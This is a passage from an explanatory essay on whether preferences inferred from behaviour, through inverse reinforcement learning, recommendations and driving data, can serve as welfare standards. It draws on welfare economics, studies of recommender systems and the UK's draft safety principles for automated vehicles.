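| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender does much better when judged by the preferences it has produced, but its recommendations have slightly negative value when judged by the preferences people had at the start. IRL usually assumes that a person's reward is fixed, so a researcher who fitted one to records from the end of this process could mistake tastes the recommender had given users for tastes they already had.

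The researchers designed the simulated users' preferences to shift, so the figures don't show how easily real people's preferences change. Not every change is harmful. Someone who learns to enjoy jazz from a good radio station has gained something, and a recommender that had to satisfy their original tastes might never play it. The comparison with random recommendations allows for some change, but people don't choose what to listen to at random.

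### Travellers whose preferences are known

Simulations can also show how each person would have fared without the recommendation, which no real log records. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulated 250 people who commute to work in a small grid-shaped city and then go out for the evening, for example to a café, a museum or a concert. Each outing's net utility is the enjoyment of the activity minus the travel cost, plus a random element. The recommenders learned from 59 days of feedback, and the researchers measured the results on day 60 and averaged them over five runs.

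The standard recommender ranked places by things like ratings, popularity and the user's past feedback. Two others used the same ranking but first removed places that failed a test:

- The benefit test keeps a place only if the estimated probability that the outing will be worth the trip is high enough, for example at least 60%.
- The regret test keeps a place only if it is not expected to fall too far short of the best available option.

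If no place passes the benefit test, the recommender makes no suggestion and people choose for themselves. Suppose the estimated enjoyment of a restaurant exceeds the travel cost by 0.1. With a standard error of 0.5, the probability that the trip is worthwhile is 58%, and the restaurant fails. Once feedback has reduced the standard error to 0.2, the probability is 69%, and the restaurant passes.

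An "oracle" that knew everyone's true preferences showed how much room there was for improvement.

| Recommender | Average net utility | Outings not worth the trip | People worse off than on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Benefit test (60%) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret test | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

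The standard recommender raised average utility by 0.037, less than the typical variation between runs, so it may not have helped at all. Nearly 40% of the people who followed its suggestion would have done better on their own, though they would all count as successes in a log of accepted suggestions. They lost 0.387 on average, which Uğurel and Yabe call the cost of over-recommendation. The regret test lowered this loss to 0.351, while the benefit test hardly changed it.

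Uğurel and Yabe's figures show that the tests close about half of the gap between the standard recommender and the oracle, and reduce the number of people harmed by at most 21%. These are substantial improvements, but smaller than the two-thirds and roughly 30% that Uğurel and Yabe claim. Some harm is unavoidable, since even the oracle left 27.8% of people worse off, partly because it did not account for traffic.

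The simulation favors the new tests in ways that real life would not. The recommender estimates utility as enjoyment minus travel cost, which is how the researchers constructed it, and the simulated people report their satisfaction after every outing they take on the recommender's advice. The ranking of average utilities stayed the same under 34 of 35 changes to the simulation's settings, but none of these changes can show whether real people's welfare fits the formula. The study does show that a recommender can serve people better by sometimes recommending nothing, if it has honest reports of how satisfied they were.

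### Answers need checking too

Real people seldom give such reports, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, and a survey is answered by 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users. Dissatisfied users would then give about 56% of the answers, although they are only 30% of all users. Collecting more answers in the same way would not correct this.

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers, because answers may not predict what people do and may be influenced by what the questioner seems to want. Such influence could have affected answers in the Twitter audit. Participants judged whether each political tweet was hostile before saying, in the last question about it, whether they wanted to see more like it. Some may have been embarrassed to say yes after calling a tweet hostile. But the embarrassment can't have been very strong, since the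 feed built from their answers kept the attacks on their opponents.

Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer a survey about a post and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay with a platform. In a study by Piccardi and others, moving hostile posts lower in people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts. Milli and colleagues consider this early evidence far from conclusive. It is also mainly evidence that listening to users need not harm the platform much. Returning to a platform the next month is a more deliberate choice than clicking on a post, but people also return out of habit.

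People may also ignore what they asked for. Suppose a viewer requests more documentaries, gets them and skips every one. The viewer may have only wanted to sound serious, or the documentaries may have been bad. The viewer may also have meant the request but given in to the temptation of a thriller. To find out, the platform could offer a setting that hides thrillers and takes a day to switch off, so that nobody can undo it on impulse. Viewers who only wanted to sound serious would probably switch it off within about a week, while those struggling with temptation would have a reason to keep it on.

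## When a recovered preference can serve as a standard

A viewer who leaves thrillers hidden for months has given the platform good evidence of what they want. Whether the platform ought to act on it is a further question. People often go from "this person acts as if they want X" to "X is good" in a single step, but the argument needs four premises:

1. The fitted reward is the one the person acts on, and not just one of the many that fit the same behaviour.
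2. The person knew the relevant facts and made no error that changed the choice.
3. The person's preference is the right standard for this decision.
4. Nobody else's interests override it.

If all four hold, the highest-scoring option is the one to choose. Otherwise, it may still be good, but the score alone doesn't show that.

### Testing the premises

Researchers need to identify more of the reward for some uses than for others. To rank two manoeuvres on the road where they recorded the driver, they need only the difference in long-run value, which behaviour reveals. To rank manoeuvres on a new road, they need the right reward. A club can compare the passes its players could have made last season more safely than it can predict how opponents would react to new tactics. A platform for serial novels can use readers' decisions to give up as a reference point for the reward, if giving up is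 worth the same to all of those readers, but a video platform that records only clicks has no such reference point.

Researchers sometimes treat fitted weights as a person's values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) estimate how much weight people give to different moral values. One of their tests uses simulated route choice on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads. They acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and they study agents guided mainly by values. Real drivers may not be guided mainly by values. If the greener route is also cheaper, a driver who only wants to save money could appear to put a large weight on the environment.

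A mistake behind a choice matters if correcting it would have changed the choice. A driver who takes a bridge to save ten minutes, when it really saves eight, has made a mistake that doesn't matter if he would have taken it to save eight. A tailgater who believes he is adding no risk may well have made one that does. The same may be true of a football coach who punts because he underrates his team's chances, or a reader who clicks on a headline about a cure and finds an advertisement.

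Even a well-informed preference can be the wrong standard. Passengers can decide how gently a car should brake, but not whether it stops at a red light. An amateur footballer who loves shooting from the halfway line can fairly judge a game by how often he got to do it, but a professional should be judged by whether he helps his club win, because that is what it pays him to do. A viewer's own taste is enough for choosing a film, but someone who has found a lump needs accurate videos about lumps, even if they prefer ones claiming that lumps are always harmless.

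To include other people's interests, economists give each person a weight. In Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, social welfare is

$$\text{welfare} = E[\,w(x) \times u(x)\,]$$

where $u(x)$ is how well person $x$ does and $w(x)$ is the weight that a planner chooses for that person. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that maximising a plain average, such as a model's accuracy, is also a choice of weights, namely equal ones.

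A reward fitted to one driver counts other people only as far as that driver cares about them. The residential shortcut saves the driver one minute and takes two from other people. If each of their minutes has weight $w$ relative to the driver's, the net benefit is $1 - 2w$, so the shortcut is worth taking only if $w$ is below one half. Pooling many drivers' trips would not solve this, because people who drive more would count for more and residents who never drive would still have no weight of their own.

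Sport is unusual because a team can ignore its opponents' wish to win, although the rules still protect them from injury. In recommendation, the effect on people other than the user depends on the item. A film that someone watches alone at home hardly affects anyone else, but a political post that insults someone affects that person, even if every reader enjoys it.

### Deferring to choice

Dalton and Ghosal describe standard welfare economics as assuming that the preferences people reveal by choosing are identical to their best interests. The main argument for this assumption is that outsiders know less than the person choosing and may impose their own tastes. For example, an engineer at a video platform may believe that documentaries are better for people than reality shows, but a nurse coming home from a night shift may have an excellent reason to want the reality show that the engineer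 doesn't know about.

Measuring well-being directly is also difficult. Bernheim argues that it raises serious conceptual problems, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention a practical one: when people rate their life satisfaction, the importance they give to each part of their lives depends on what they happen to be thinking about.

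But outsiders sometimes know more than the person choosing, as an insurer with millions of customers knows far more about the risks of tailgating than the tailgater does. Choices can also conflict. Infante and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and then asked at which prices they would sell it valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money, so deferring to choice gives two answers about what the mug is worth.

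### Discarding suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge welfare by people's choices even when those choices conflict. They argue that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reflect a hidden utility. A utility function that represents someone's choices only restates them, so in their view it can help predict behaviour but has no direct role in judging welfare. The same would apply to a reward learned by IRL.

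Under their rule, option $x$ is better for a person than option $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the "ancillary conditions". These are circumstances that affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant, such as the layout of a menu or the time of the decision. For example, Infante and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers picked a snack for delivery a week later. Workers who decided in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, even though the delivery time was the same.

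Suppose a platform asks a viewer what to play at 11 pm, sometimes in the morning and sometimes at 11 pm.

| Options | Choice in the morning | Choice at 11 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary or thriller | Documentary | Thriller |
| Documentary or shopping channel | Documentary | Documentary |
| Thriller or shopping channel | Thriller | Thriller |

The rule ranks both programmes above the shopping channel but does not rank them against each other. Discarding the 11 pm choices would put the documentary first, and discarding the morning ones would put the thriller first. The choices alone don't show which set to discard, and Bernheim and Rangel note that people can argue for either. Viewers may judge better at a distance from temptation, or they may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close.

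Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out in front of a car doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit. The same reasoning would exclude a click on a misleading headline, and the tailgater's driving if a simple test showed that he didn't know the risk.

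Maximum-entropy IRL instead gives the highest value to whatever the person chooses most often. Bernheim and Rangel reject a similar rule because there are many ways to count how often someone chooses something, and because people may choose best in a rare situation. For example, a viewer might pick a three-hour thriller on nine nights out of ten, and a documentary on the one night when the screen shows how long each will take.

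Bernheim and Rangel's rule may give too little guidance. The driver behind the lorry sometimes overtakes and sometimes stays behind. If those trips don't differ in any way that matters, the rule ranks neither action above the other. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* points out that an approach that gives little guidance about welfare has few other merits worth discussing. Bernheim and Rangel expect their rule to be useful when people's inconsistencies are small, but the inconsistencies may be large when clicks depend heavily on where an item appears on the screen.

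### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Infante and colleagues report the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view, from a 2012 book, that preferences are at best evidence of what is good for a person. They can be evidence because people usually have reasonable beliefs about what is good for them and take those beliefs into account. On his view, satisfying a preference is not what makes someone better off, even when the preference is informed and rational.

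A person's choice is poor evidence of what benefits them when it rests on false beliefs, when something like inattention or addiction distorts it, or when they aren't trying to benefit themselves. A driver who makes a long detour to take a stranger to hospital prefers the detour but is not better off for it, so a navigation app that used this trip to plan his next one would serve him badly.

Hausman, like many behavioural economists, wants to work out what people would prefer without such distortions. Infante and colleagues doubt that everyone has such a preference. They imagine a man with ordinary tastes but perfect knowledge, intelligence and self-control, and ask whether the position of the cream cake on a cafeteria counter would still affect his choice. Perfect reasoning doesn't rule that out, and it doesn't determine whether the mug is really worth $3.12 or $7.12.

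They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying one energy supplier more than another charges for exactly the same product. The cheaper offer is better whatever the customer thinks. This exception also covers much of sport, where a serve that wins more games is objectively better, and choices between routes that differ only in travel time. But neither a documentary nor a thriller is objectively better than the other, so it is much harder to say which choice a distortion has caused.

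### Standards suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that most AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. People form their preferences from values and reasons, and the usual theory of rational choice explains how to satisfy preferences but not which ones are acceptable. They propose instead that a system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

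They accept learned rewards in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost or comfort against time, and a learned reward can represent the trade-off. This is often true of choosing a route, but not of choosing what someone will watch, read and believe for years.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that someone who compares two outputs is often judging how good each is *of its kind*, rather than saying which they want. A Waymo rater who deducts two points for a slow reaction is applying a standard of good driving, even if she drives differently herself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this view and adds that preferences collected once stay fixed while users and the world change.

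A defender of preferences can ask what gives these standards authority, if not that people want them or would want them after thinking about it. People negotiating a standard also need some way to settle disagreements, and the result can be a bad rule. The lane-keeping rule in EPDMS is also a standard for a role, yet it can penalise a driver for moving over to pass a stopped lorry, so written standards need testing as much as learned rewards do.

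### Careful and competent drivers

Britain is developing a standard of this kind for self-driving cars. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be written with the aim that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use will make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

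The government published a draft statement of safety principles for consultation in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The consultation ended on 9 September, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The department will next analyse the responses, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect, and the official online text of the Act still marks section 2 as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

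The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers. The department explains that this is higher than the average, because the average includes drivers who are distracted, impaired or drunk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful drivers cover 95% of all miles and crash once every million miles, while other drivers crash 20 times as often. The average is then 1.95 crashes per million miles, almost twice the careful rate, so a car that drove exactly like traffic as a whole would fail the standard.

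People disagreed about how high to set the safety standard for self-driving vehicles. The Law Commissions, which advise on reforming the law, had proposed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

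There is also no agreed definition of a careful and competent driver. The draft relies on ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. The department rejected a numerical target for crashes, partly because the first fleets will be too small to test one. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

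Under the tenth principle, human driving data used to judge whether a vehicle is safe should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places and circumstances. Likeness to rush-hour traffic on US Highway 101 would therefore be poor evidence of safety. A manufacturer could instead fit a reward to carefully selected drivers, perhaps examiners, and compare the car with similar drivers.

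Selecting drivers resembles Bernheim and Rangel's method of discarding suspect choices, but the reason for excluding a record is different. A drunk driver's record is unsuitable because he endangers other people, whether or not he understood the risk. Selection cannot establish how heavily a reward should penalise a crash, because even the examiners' records would contain too few crashes.

The draft also protects people outside the car. Under the sixth principle, self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Suppose they cut injuries among car occupants from 100 to 70 but raised injuries among pedestrians from 20 to 30. Total injuries would fall from 120 to 100, but pedestrian injuries would rise by half. A reward learned from drivers and passengers could easily fail to account for this increase. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For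 Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne describe a law firm's complaint that the seventh principle is still too weak, because being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds like a lower standard than careful and competent drivers already meet.

### The score in sport

Sport has an easier standard to apply, because everyone who enters a competition accepts its rules and scoring. The score doesn't depend on what players usually do, so analysts can use it to show that a common habit is a mistake, as they did with punting on fourth down.

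However, the score only shows who won. A youth coach who gives every child equal playing time may lose more matches and still be doing the job well. Clubs and parents then need to agree on what else they want from the coach, and they could not find that out from a reward learned from other coaches.

### What could guide recommendation

Recommendation has no agreed standard comparable to the careful and competent driver in driving or the final score in sport. Consent, user controls and duties to users could each supply part of one.

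A reader who agrees that a platform may learn from their reading has less reason to complain when it does. But agreeing is also a choice, and like other choices it can be badly informed. Few people who click through a page of terms expect the platform to use what it learns to charge them more after a cliffhanger.

User controls can justify more than evidence of a preference alone, because a setting is also an instruction. If a passenger asks a taxi driver to take the coast road, the driver should take it, even if the passenger's earlier trips suggest he would enjoy the motorway more. A recommender should likewise follow a viewer's request for no new videos after 11 pm.

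Bernheim and Rangel would not accept that the setting shows what is best for the viewer. In their framework, a choice about later choices is just another choice, and giving it priority requires a judgement that choices cannot justify. The same would be true of a viewer with an impulsive self and a reflective self. But the platform can respect an instruction without knowing which self is right. It must make the setting easy to find and understand, because viewers who leave a default in place without noticing it have not given an instruction.

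A duty to users would resemble a doctor's duty to act in a patient's interests even when another treatment would pay better. It could forbid a platform from making videos harder to stop just to lengthen sessions. Deciding what is in users' interests would be the hard part, and a platform that earns money from viewing time has a reason to decide in its own favour. An outside body would probably have to define the duty and check whether platforms meet it.

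A duty to act as a guardian would matter most for people who cannot give sensible instructions. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that young children's decisions are inherently suspect, and that a planner could instead use the choices of similar people with sound judgement. Infante and colleagues point out that a two-year-old who wants more chocolate is not making a mistake, because the child really will enjoy it. A parent who refuses is acting as a guardian. A video service for small children would have to do the same, and it could not use their clicks to learn when to stop playing videos.

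A duty to users would not protect everyone else. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' stated wishes still contained attacks on the users' political opponents. Protecting the people attacked would take a separate rule that applies even when every user is happy with the feed.
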